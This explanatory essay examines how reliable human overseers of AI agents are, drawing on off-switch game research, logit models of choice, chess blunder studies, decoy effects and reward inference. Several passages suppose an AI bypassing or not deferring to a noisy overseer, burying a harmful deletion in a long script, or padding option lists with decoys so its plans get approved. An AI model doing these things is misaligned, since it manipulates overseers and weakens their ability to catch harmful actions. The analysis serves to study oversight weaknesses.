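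Having separate error rates for good and bad actions improves the model. If the human refuses a share f of good actions and stops a share c of bad ones, asking is better than acting when H/B is greater than f/c. An AI can therefore have good reason to ask for permission and still be dangerous, if the overseer nearly always says yes. Suppose an overseer refuses only 1% of harmless commands but stops only 14% of dangerous ones, about the rate in the Anthropic experiment with paid testers. For the deletion, f/c is 0.07 and H/B is 0.78, so the agent should ask. But asking this overseer is worth only 0.29, compared with 0.2 for acting alone and 0.9 for asking a perfect overseer, because 86% of the expected harm remains.

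However, the five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues say. Their formula multiplies the human's average chance of being right by the average stake, which is correct if the error rate is the same at every stake. But a noisily rational human is right more often when more is at stake, so the formula is wrong for them. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and β = 1. The human's approvals then preserve an average value of 4.9, while the formula gives 4.3. For such a person, the AI has to weight each chance of being right by the value at stake.

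In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) set out to model where the AI's uncertainty comes from. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the human first sends a list of comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with one amount of butter to a risotto with another. The AI estimates the human's values from the list, then decides whether to act, ask or do nothing.

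The follow-up paper reaches much the same conclusions as the original. If the human is perfectly rational, the AI never has a reason to bypass them. If the human makes mistakes, the AI asks only when it is uncertain, and not always then. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's values, as an ordinary neural network does, never asked, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Penalizing messages makes asking less attractive, and an AI with no uncertainty then refuses to ask even a perfectly rational human.

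Benavoli and colleagues tried two models of human error. One uses Thurstone's normally distributed noise, which makes large mistakes even rarer than they are under the logit rule. In the other, a person can't distinguish two options whose values differ by less than some threshold but never errs when they differ by more, so mistakes happen only when little is at stake. The agreement with the 2016 results shows that those results don't depend on the exact shape of the logit curve. Neither model has an error floor, so the agreement doesn't show that the results would hold with one.

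Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, address the problem more directly. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework to which the off-switch game belongs, a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. Freedman and Gleave find that the AI can have a reason to disobey if the game lasts more than one round, if the human is not perfectly rational, or if asking the human carries a penalty. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, an AI told to shut down after a bad proposal may stay on because it might have a better proposal for the next round. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, because the AI can then treat "shut down" as meaning that none of its proposals are worth hearing.

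Their overseer wrongly shuts down a good plan 10% of the time, and they argue that errors will become more common as plans get longer and more complex. The logit rule often predicts the opposite, because it makes errors rarer when more is at stake, and a long plan often has more at stake than a short one. They suggest asking the human to judge small steps, which are easier to evaluate, but an assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

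Under the logit rule with a constant β, dividing a plan into small steps would make oversight worse. If an overseer with β = 1 judges a harmful plan with a gap of 10 as a whole, the expected loss is 0.0005 units. If the overseer instead judges it as ten separate steps that each do 1 unit of harm, the expected loss is 2.7 units, almost 6,000 times as much, because the rule makes mistakes more likely when less is at stake. Freedman and Gleave's advice is sensible only if β is higher for simple questions than for complicated ones. That is plausible, but it would mean that β depends on the difficulty of the decision, so we couldn't apply a value measured on easy questions to hard ones.

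*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With a noisily rational human, the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. This is fine if the robot's model of the human is right. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot can do worse than one that simply obeys, so the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience for now. It also states that humans are not truly noisily rational. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a related objection to the off-switch game itself. An AI whose reward model contains errors can lose its reason to defer, even though the off switch is meant to protect against such errors.

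Other extensions change parts of the game other than the human's errors. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human when each knows something the other doesn't. Agrawal and colleagues keep the logit human and find that AIs that would each defer alone may stop deferring when they act together. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the interaction over many steps and lets the human decide when to look, so the original game is the special case in which the human always looks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the AI must allow for options the human has never ranked against each other.

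In all these designs, the AI's deference depends on a calculation of the value of the human's judgment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) removes that dependence by giving the AI five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and success at the task last. No expected benefit from the task, however large, can then outweigh deference. Such an agent would ask our programmer about the deletion even if it had good evidence that the programmer approves most requests without reading them. However, the priority order doesn't make the programmer's answer any more reliable.

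## Does the randomness in human choice follow the rule?

The results about vetoes depend on how people actually choose. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which shows that their choices are partly random. The shape of that randomness is much harder to establish.

### The same question, asked twice

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure what money was worth to people by offering them bets. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* how ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard played a version of poker dice, each with a dollar to gamble. The experimenters showed a hand, such as a pair of sixes, and named a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won the prize if the roll beat the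 hand, and lost 5 cents if it didn't.

According to expected utility theory, which was then becoming the standard account of choice under risk, each person should refuse a bet whenever the prize is below some amount and accept it whenever the prize is above that amount. The subjects had no such sharp cutoff. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2018) reproduces the record of one subject who had about an even chance of winning. As the prize grew, the subject accepted the bet more often, passing half the time at about 10.7 cents. Mosteller and Nogee defined indifference as that halfway point, an idea they borrowed from Thurstone. If we offer someone a bet at that point twice, we should get two different answers half the time. For a bet they accept nine times in ten, we should get different answers 18% of the time.

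So far this is what the logit rule predicts. Each subject had a card showing whether an offer was better or worse, on average, than not playing (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*), but none of them simply followed it.

Some of the behaviour wasn't noise, though. One subject rarely bet against a particular hand, although he accepted bets for the same prize or less against a hand that was harder to beat. He explained afterwards that he thought the first hand was unlucky.

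Later experimenters asked more systematic questions. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, used 100 pairwise choices, which they repeated on a separate occasion. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, put average consistency in repeated risky choices at about 75 to 85%, which means that people reverse themselves on 15 to 25% of questions. If all the questions were equally hard, this would correspond to departing from one's usual answer 8 to 15% of the time. (Someone who departs from it with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e).)

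A reversal rate measures only noise, so it would miss the mistake of a programmer who believes a misleading label and approves the same destructive command every time.

### Noise that grows with the amounts

Orme and Hey added an error from a standard normal distribution to each gamble's expected utility, so the noise was the same size for every question. Chen and Liu describe later models in which the size of the noise varies from question to question. An experiment by Khaw and colleagues shows why economists wanted models that let it vary.

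Twenty Columbia University students each made several hundred choices between a certain amount of money and a 58% chance of a prize. The six certain amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was one to four times the certain amount. The experimenters avoided round numbers because they wanted students to judge the amounts rather than do mental arithmetic. Every combination came up several times, in random order.

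If value is proportional to money and β is constant, the students should have become much more decisive as the amounts grew. When the prize is twice the certain amount, someone who cares only about the average payoff should find the gamble better by $0.89 at the bottom of the range and by $5.02 at the top. A person who errs 27% of the time on the small gamble should err about 0.35% of the time on the large one.

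Instead, the students' chance of gambling depended almost entirely on the *ratio* of the prize to the certain amount. The curves for the six amounts nearly coincided, though the $31.40 curve was somewhat out of line, so the noise grew roughly in proportion to the payoffs. As we saw when comparing the derivations, higher stakes don't make an overseer with this kind of noise choose more reliably. But the largest prize was about $126 and nobody could lose their own money, so the experiment is better evidence about how people perceive modest sums than about how they behave when they are frightened.

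One could keep β constant by measuring value as the logarithm of money. Equal ratios of money then count as equal differences in value, and the logit rule fits much better. This is a reasonable repair, but it gives up the rule's reassuring prediction that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 no longer widens the differences in value between options.

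Khaw and colleagues explain the result by comparing it to perception. When people guess how many dots are on a screen, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than their difference. Perhaps the mind stores sums of money in the same rough way. A sensible person should adjust these rough impressions towards typical amounts, which makes large prizes seem smaller than they are. That would explain why the poker-dice player wanted 10.7 cents when about 10 would have been fair. In this account, noise in a person's impressions causes both the randomness and the bias in their choices. The logit rule can't reproduce this because it adds noise after the person has worked out the values.

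### Rescaling by the range

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a different correction, *contextual utility*. It divides the value gap by the range between the best and worst outcomes that could follow from the options on offer:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(κ × d / range)).

The constant κ plays the part of β, but it has no unit, because the unit of value cancels.

If our programmer thinks a command is equally likely to be harmless, worth 1 unit, or to delete data, a loss of 7, then approving is worth −3 on average and refusing is worth 0. The gap is 3 and the range of payoffs is 8. The logit rule with β = 1 gives an error rate of 4.7%, as does contextual utility with κ = 8. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the logit rule predicts one error in ten trillion decisions. The error rate under contextual utility is still 4.7%, because the gap and the range have both grown tenfold.

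Contextual utility suits laboratory gambles, where experimenters choose a handful of outcomes and display them all. Its predictions become implausible when one outcome is extreme and very unlikely. Suppose the programmer also sees a one-in-a-million chance of losing 7,000 units. This hardly changes the average value of approving, but it stretches the range from 8 to about 7,000, which raises the predicted error rate to almost 50%. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility would make a fairly clear decision almost random. So contextual utility explains better than constant noise why error rates might not fall as the stakes rise, but we shouldn't use it to calculate the error rate for a catastrophe.

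### A cautious person who gambles more

Adding the same noise to everyone's values creates another problem. In 2018, the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed that standard logit models of risk can predict that a more risk-averse person will gamble more.

For example, someone might choose between $4 for certain and a coin flip that pays either $1 or $10. Economists often describe caution with a number r and give a sum of money x the value x^(1 − r)/(1 − r), or the logarithm of x when r = 1. At r = 0 the person cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means more caution. The table shows how often each person takes the coin flip under the logit rule with β = 10 and under contextual utility with κ = 10.

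| Risk aversion r | Logit rule | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.7% |

In the logit column, the most cautious person gambles about eight times as often as the person with r = 2, because a high r squeezes values together. To someone with r = 10, $4 and $10 are worth almost the same, and even $1 and $4 differ by only about 0.11 units. The coin flip is clearly the worse option for this person, but the difference in value is so small that noise of a fixed size swamps it. As r increases further, the predicted rate of gambling approaches 50%.

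Contextual utility avoids the problem here because the range shrinks along with the gap. Apesteguia and Ballester instead recommend putting the randomness into the person's taste for risk. The person has a slightly different r on each occasion and chooses perfectly according to it. Someone whose r is usually higher then gambles less often, as they should.

We could also fix the logit rule by giving more cautious people a higher β, but β has no meaning without a unit, and here the unit changes with the trait we want to compare. Under the rule, someone who takes this coin flip about a fifth of the time could have an r of 0.8 or nearly 5, so we can't tell from their answers to this one question whether they are mildly or extremely cautious. A company that hired unusually cautious overseers and predicted their vetoes with such a model could wrongly conclude that it had hired careless ones.

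### Errors in solved chess endgames

It's often unclear whether a choice between gambles is a mistake or a matter of taste. But in chess endgames with six or fewer pieces, we know which moves throw away a win or a draw, because computers have worked out the result of every position, assuming perfect play from both sides.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call such a move a blunder. They collected 24.6 million decisions from online amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments. For the amateurs, they focused on fast games with three minutes per player. They then asked whether the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player or the time left on the clock best predicts a blunder.

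Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. They found that a one-parameter formula captures how real error rates rise with this share. The formula assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players.

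This is the logit rule with only two levels of value, and c is exp(βd). If nine of ten legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of 38% for the amateurs and 8% for the tournament players. If only one of the ten is a blunder, the rates are 0.7% and 0.1%. The rule summarises millions of decisions by trained people fairly well, but it counts turning a win into a draw the same as turning it into a loss, so we can't tell from the fit whether worse mistakes are rarer.

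To compare the three predictors, Anderson and colleagues built a set of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to identify the blunders. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

Once the program had data on difficulty, adding information about the players and the clock did not improve its predictions. The share of blunders alone gave 73% accuracy. In a related test, 720 volunteers saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

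The share of possible moves that were blunders had a surprisingly large effect. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. An amateur rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left, in a position where 40% of moves were blunders, was less likely to blunder than one rated 1800 with most of a minute left and 80% blunders. Beyond about ten seconds, more time on the clock helped little. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, presumably because they slowed down when they didn't know what to play.

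These comparisons depend on how much each factor varied. Difficulty ranged from positions where only one possible move was a blunder to positions where only one was sound, while all the amateurs were playing fast chess. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, which they could do for 25 common positions, skill mattered more and predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. So these results don't show that the choice of overseer is unimportant. But an overseer's average error rate over a month of ordinary approvals is a poor guide to how they will do on an unusually confusing one.

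In a few positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which is a more serious problem for the logit rule. If skill were only a higher β, this couldn't happen, because a higher β always shifts choices towards better moves. The stronger players couldn't have been setting a trap, because they already had a forced win and gave it up. Presumably they had learned something that works in most positions but misled them in these.

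### The best move or the first good one

In the logit rule, a person compares all the options and picks whichever looks best. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2026) tested this rule against a model of satisficing, in which a person considers the options one at a time and stops at the first that looks good enough. In both models, the evaluations are noisy, and noisier for more complex options.

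Both kinds of player make mistakes, so an error rate won't distinguish them. Salant and Spenkuch distinguish them by testing how a player's chance of choosing one winning move changes when another becomes harder to evaluate but still wins.

- If the player picks the best-looking move, the others should lose. A noisier impression is more often very high or very low, and a move that sometimes looks brilliant will beat its rivals more often.
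- If the player stops at the first good-enough move, the others should gain. A winning move normally looks good enough, so extra noise mostly creates occasions on which it doesn't. The player then rejects it and carries on looking.

Salant and Spenkuch applied the test to games played on Lichess, a chess site, between 2013 and 2020. They left out each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions, so that everyone in the sample was experienced. That left about 227 million decisions by 237,000 players. Players had an average of 20.6 legal moves, of which 15.5 kept the win, and they chose a move that gave up the win 6% of the time. They went on to win 74% of games after a move that kept the win, but only 31% after a mistake.

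To measure complexity, they counted how many moves it would take to force checkmate and how many replies the opponent would have. They checked both measures in an experiment with 3,966 online players, who each saw up to 25 positions and judged whether a highlighted move was winning, drawing or losing. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift certificates. Players misjudged 37% of the moves and did worse on more complex ones. The distance to checkmate mattered more than the number of replies.

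In the Lichess games, for each additional move that one winning line needed to reach checkmate, the player was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose a different winning move. The effect had the same sign in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in slow games, and when none of the winning moves was easy to spot. Salant and Spenkuch also ran the test separately on each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions in the sample, and could reject the best-looking-move model for more than 80% of them.

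Salant and Spenkuch test whether players avoid long lines simply because they like to win quickly. They compare moves that are equally far from checkmate but leave the opponent different numbers of replies. The more complex of these moves tend to lead to slightly faster wins, yet players still avoid them, which a preference for quick wins would not explain.

The test assumes that complexity makes a move harder to judge without making it look worse on average, and that players are as likely to consider a complex move as a simple one. A player who compared every move but rated the hard-to-judge ones lower would produce the same pattern. So the result is strong evidence against the logit rule, in which players compare all the moves without penalizing complex ones, and weaker evidence that players stop at the first good move they find.

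### From the chessboard to the approval prompt

The Lichess data also give the rule some support. By Salant and Spenkuch's counts, players chose 6.2% of the winning moves available to them, 1.4% of the drawing moves and 0.5% of the losing moves, so worse mistakes were rarer. If a draw is worth half a win, the logit rule predicts the same proportional drop at each step, and the rates actually fell by factors of about 4.6 and 3. That is a reasonable match for raw counts that mix easy positions with hard ones. But chess has only these two steps, so it can't show whether the decline continues when a mistake is a thousand times worse.

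The effect of complexity is more worrying for oversight. Greater complexity made players less likely to choose winning moves and more likely to choose losing ones. When a losing move's complexity, measured by distance to checkmate, was one standard deviation higher, players chose it about 0.2 percentage points more often, on a base of 0.47%.

The same thing could happen to our programmer. Suppose they approve any command that seems to do no harm, and they judge harm with a normally distributed error. If a deletion does 7 units of harm and the error has a standard deviation of 3.5 units, they approve it 2.3% of the time. If the agent buries the same deletion in a long script and the standard deviation doubles, they approve it 16% of the time. The value gap hasn't changed, so a logit rule with constant β would predict no difference.

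When the agent offers several plans, it matters whether the programmer looks for the best one or settles for one that is good enough. A programmer who stops at the first acceptable plan is more likely to choose a plan if the agent lists it earlier, and the logit rule doesn't account for order. The distinction hardly matters when the programmer only has to approve or refuse a single command.

Chess players mostly have better conditions for making good decisions than overseers do. They have made thousands of similar decisions, they know all the rules, and an opponent often punishes their mistakes within seconds. They also know that every move matters, whereas an overseer may go for weeks without seeing a dangerous command. But the typical Lichess player spent only a second or two on each move, and an overseer can take longer.

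The logit rule is still a useful approximation when people of similar skill make decisions of similar complexity with similar ranges of outcomes. If we fit β to some of those decisions, it should predict the rest fairly well. But a β fitted to decisions about one-line file deletions doesn't apply to decisions about a forty-line script that changes a production database, even if we know exactly how much more harm the script could do.

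## Does the set of options on offer change what people prefer?

The programmer's agent may offer the overseer several plans and ask which one to carry out, instead of asking for a yes or no. Usually the agent also decides which plans to list. People's choices often depend on what is listed, and even an option that almost nobody picks can change which of the others they choose. Under the logit rule, the selection of plans would be harmless, because IIA prevents a third plan from changing the odds between the first two.

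### Copies of the same option

The simplest problem comes from copies, such as the blue bus that the logit rule wrongly predicts will take travellers from the train. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people respond to copies this way by asking online workers to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Forty people could go round the left or take an equally short path round the right, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had the same left path but three similar paths on the right. Under the logit rule, only 23% of this second group should have gone left, but 41% did. That is just 15 people, but the difference from 23% is bigger than chance would usually produce. The result is statistically compatible with 47.5%, the share we should expect if people treat the three right-hand paths as one.

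There are two well-developed repairs. One is the nested logit model, which grew out of research on travel in the 1970s. It gives a group of n similar and equally good options the weight

n^θ × exp(β × value),

where θ measures how different the members are. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary logit rule, and at θ = 0 the whole group counts as a single option.

Bobu and colleagues wanted a rule for robot movements, which shade into each other and don't fall into neat groups. They divide each option's usual weight by the number of options that resemble it, including itself:

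exp(β × value) / (number of similar options).

A near-copy adds almost one to this number, and a very different option adds almost nothing.

The earlier deletion example shows how much this matters. The agent lists ten wordings of the same deletion beside a single "refuse", when refusing is better by 7 units and β = 1.

| Rule | Chance that the programmer approves the deletion |
|---|---|
| Logit | 1 in 110 |
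| Nested logit, θ = 0.5 | 1 in 350 |
| Nested logit, θ = 0 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Similarity rule of Bobu and colleagues | 1 in 1,100 |

The last two rows match the error rate for a single wording, as they should. But this assumes that the programmer notices the similarity, which depends on how the agent describes the plans. If the agent calls one version "archive cleanup", another "index maintenance" and a third "storage optimisation", the programmer may well treat them as separate plans, and then the first row is closer to the truth.

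### Options that help their neighbours

Copies are an extreme case of the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes more from the options it resembles than from the others. In the grid experiment, the odds of the left path against an average right path rose from about 0.9 to about 2 when the extra paths appeared. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory to explain the effect, in which people pick a feature they care about, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. A traveller who wants to avoid traffic discards all the buses at once, however many there are.

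Two other effects are harder to account for because the new option makes an existing one more popular. In the *attraction effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. Researchers call the new option the decoy, the option that clearly beats it the target, and the other the competitor.

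Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated the effect with 153 business students. In one question, two cars differed in ride quality and fuel economy, and 44% of students chose the first. When the choices also included a decoy, a third car that was worse than the first but not worse than the second, 66% chose the first. Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of students choosing the target, the option the decoy was worse than, by an average of 9 percentage points, though only about 2% chose the decoy itself. The effect was much weaker when the same students answered again two weeks later without the decoys, with the target's share at 53%, compared with 56% when the decoys were included. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

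In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among calculators; those with more functions were more likely to need repair. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair got 26% of the choices when it was the simplest of three, and 48% when it was in the middle. On average, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points. The effect also appeared when students couldn't choose the extreme option. A battery that lasted 12 hours got 40% of the choices when it wasn't in the middle, and 66% when an unavailable battery made it the middle option.

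Nested logit can't produce either effect, because in that model a new option never increases an old option's share. The similarity rule predicts the opposite of the attraction effect. Suppose the target and the competitor each have a 50% share, β = 1, and we add a decoy that closely resembles the target but is 3 units worse. The rule then treats the target as one of a pair and cuts its share to 33%, while the competitor's rises to 66%. Both repairs can handle copies, but we would need a different kind of model to handle decoys.

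### Where the effects vanish or reverse

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the attraction effect mostly appears when researchers describe every option with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognise at least part of what they were choosing. The decoys included a mouldy orange, diluted Kool-Aid and a flat with a dirty window. None of the studies produced a significant attraction effect, and in one, about bottled water, the target's share fell from 70% to 52%.

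Their best evidence comes from gambles, because they could change the display without changing the options. People chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, sometimes with a decoy worse than the unlikely one. Some people saw the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Large prize | Display | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | Chose it with the decoy present |
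|---|---|---|---|
| $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 worked reliably. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

Defenders replied that some of these experiments could not have produced the effect. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) summarises their argument that the effect occurs only if people notice that the target is better than the decoy and the decoy isn't repulsive. That objection is fair for the experiment with the mouldy orange, but it doesn't explain the results with gambles. People rarely chose the decoy with either display, so they evidently saw that it was worse. When Frederick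 and colleagues asked another group to estimate the chances from the wheels, the average answers were almost exactly right.

Context effects also occur in choices that don't involve numbers. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013) found them when people had to pick the largest of several rectangles. This matters for oversight because the question has a right answer, so we can't dismiss the shift as a matter of taste. But *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reports that the attraction effect appears when the rectangles are close together in a row and reverses when they form a triangle. *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022) also found the reversed effect in choices between lotteries. Its 55 participants each made about 1,400 choices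 between options displayed as coloured bars in a triangle, and on average the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled.

The largest recent test supports the original finding. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their method in advance, gave 2,293 people 12 choices each among products such as flats, laptops and highlighters, and found a robust attraction effect. For walking shoes, the target received 62% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, where 50% would mean no effect. A typing error had made one of the decoy shoes much less comfortable than planned. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last. Arranging the options in rows or columns made no difference,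 although several earlier studies had found that the arrangement could weaken or even reverse context effects.

It seems safe to conclude that the attraction effect is real and that its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the options are displayed. This makes the logit rule hard to correct, because no single adjustment would work for tables of numbers, paragraphs of text and diagrams alike.

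### When the agent writes the menu

None of these experiments involved people supervising an AI, but it isn't hard to see how the effects could carry over. Suppose the agent offers the programmer two ways to clear out old records:

- Plan A backs up the records first. It takes 40 minutes and carries practically no risk.
- Plan B deletes them in place. It takes 5 minutes and has a 3% chance of destroying customers' data.

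The programmer is torn between plans A and B. The agent then adds plan C, which takes 10 minutes and has a 4% chance of destroying data. Nobody should choose C, but B is both faster and safer than C, which gives the programmer a reason to like B. Alternatively, the agent could add a reckless plan that takes ten seconds, which would make B look like a sensible compromise. Neither addition changes the value of B. An agent that learns from which of its plans people accept could pick up the habit of writing lists that get its plans accepted, without intending to influence the choice.

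In the car question, the decoy raised the odds in favour of the target from about 0.8 to 1.9. Under the logit rule with β = 1, that is equivalent to adding 0.9 units to the target's value. If a decoy always had this effect, it would matter a great deal to a programmer who is torn between two plans and much less to one who sees a large difference. With plan A better by 7 units, a decoy favouring plan B would raise the chance of choosing B from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 450. The true increase may be smaller, since Spektor, Kellen and Klauer note that the attraction effect seems to depend on people finding the two main options about equally good.

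That is reassuring only if the overseer knows how much is at stake. If the real risk is 60% but a programmer believes the 3% figure, they may be torn between A and B, and the decoy then has its full effect on a serious decision. Decoys are therefore most dangerous when the overseer lacks information, and the agent may control both which options the overseer sees and what the overseer knows about them.

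Some natural safeguards, such as making overseers accountable for their choices, could make things worse. Simonson told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. The attraction effect was 17 points larger in the first group, while the compromise effect hardly changed. An overseer who has to log a reason can easily write "It beat plan C on both time and risk." Extra time may not help either. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth report that people show stronger attraction and compromise effects when they have longer to decide.

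The options on offer still affect choices when the consequences are real, at least in shops. In the studies that Lang reviews, the attraction effect was larger when people had to pay for what they chose, while the compromise effect was smaller in two studies and unchanged in a third. Expertise looks more promising as a remedy, since several studies found weaker effects among people who knew the products well, though others found no difference. An overseer who understands databases would probably ask why plan C was there.

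Companies could also have the agent propose one plan at a time, or have a separate program with no stake in the outcome draw up the list. They could easily check for decoys by deleting the option that nobody chose and showing the shorter list to a second overseer. If the logit rule were right, the odds of choosing one remaining plan over another wouldn't change.

### Comparing only two

A choice between two options avoids violations of IIA, since there is no third option to add or take away. This is one advantage of the paired comparisons that developers use to train reward models, but people's answers can still depend on how developers ask the question.

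The gambles in the table above show that the display alone can change people's choices. Without a decoy, 14% of people chose the risky gamble when they read the chances as numbers, and 24% did when they saw them on a wheel. For the smaller prizes, the figures were 21% and 34%. The prizes and chances were the same in each comparison. A reward model would represent the difference in choices as a difference in people's values.

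The order of the two options can matter as well. Much of the recent evidence concerns programs that stand in for human judges. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) examines one that had learned from people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. The paper scored each pair in both orders and found that the part of the score that depended on order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one such program's accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the answers swapped places. People may be much less sensitive to order than these programs, but companies that replace human raters with them need to worry about it.

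According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is greatest when the two answers are close in quality. We would expect this if position acted as a fixed bonus in the logit rule. Suppose a rater with β = 1 overrates the first answer by one unit. When the real gap in quality is one unit, the rater picks the worse answer 12% of the time if the better one comes first and 50% if it comes second.

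The standard precaution is to randomise the order. The average error rate is then 31%, compared with 27% for a rater without this bias. Randomising stops the bias from favouring either answer, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. An analyst who fitted the plain rule to these answers would estimate β at 0.8 and mistake the bias for noise.

Earlier questions can also affect a rater's later choices. Lang describes a *background contrast effect*, in which the trade-off between price and quality in one set of products changes what people choose from the next. Similarly, a rater who has just compared twenty pairs of reckless plans may find a careless one more attractive than they otherwise would. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the broader worry that paid raters' working conditions could shift their judgments for long periods. It proposes ways to audit for this but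 doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Asking for a rating instead of a comparison creates a problem of scale. A rater who gives the first summary 90 out of 100 has little room left if a much better one follows. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written up in 2022) compared six ways of collecting opinions. Its 360 participants gave feedback to a program that was adjusting either the summary of a news article or the colours of a photograph. People spent less time per item when choosing between two results than when rating one at a time. However, a choice between two doesn't show how much better the winner is, so Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank several results and indicate how far apart they are.

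Asking people to rank three or more results at once collects more information per question than asking them to compare two, but the additional results may affect which of any two they prefer. If the system learning from the rankings also chooses which results appear together, its designers should show the same two results alongside different alternatives and check whether their order changes.

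## What goes wrong when an AI infers values with the wrong model of human error?

Decoys, displays and the order of the options can change what people choose without changing what they want. An AI that learns from those choices has to decide how much of each one reflects the person's values and how much is error. Researchers call this *reward inference*, and they call the AI's model of the person *misspecified* if it doesn't match how people really choose. With a misspecified model, more data can make the AI more confident in a wrong answer.

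### A price that isn't a preference

*Anchoring* is a bias in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

Suppose our programmer's agent also orders equipment. A keyboard is worth $40 to the programmer, but when the agent asks what they would pay, their answers vary with a standard deviation of $10. If the agent could get 100 independent answers, their average would almost certainly be within $3 of the true value, because answers that are too high cancel answers that are too low.

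Now suppose the programmer's social security number ends in 80, and the agent always asks first whether they would pay $80. This pulls their answers a quarter of the way from $40 to $80, to an average of $50. After 100 questions the agent is confident that the keyboard is worth between $48 and $52 to them, and after 10,000 it is practically certain of $50, because asking more questions averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

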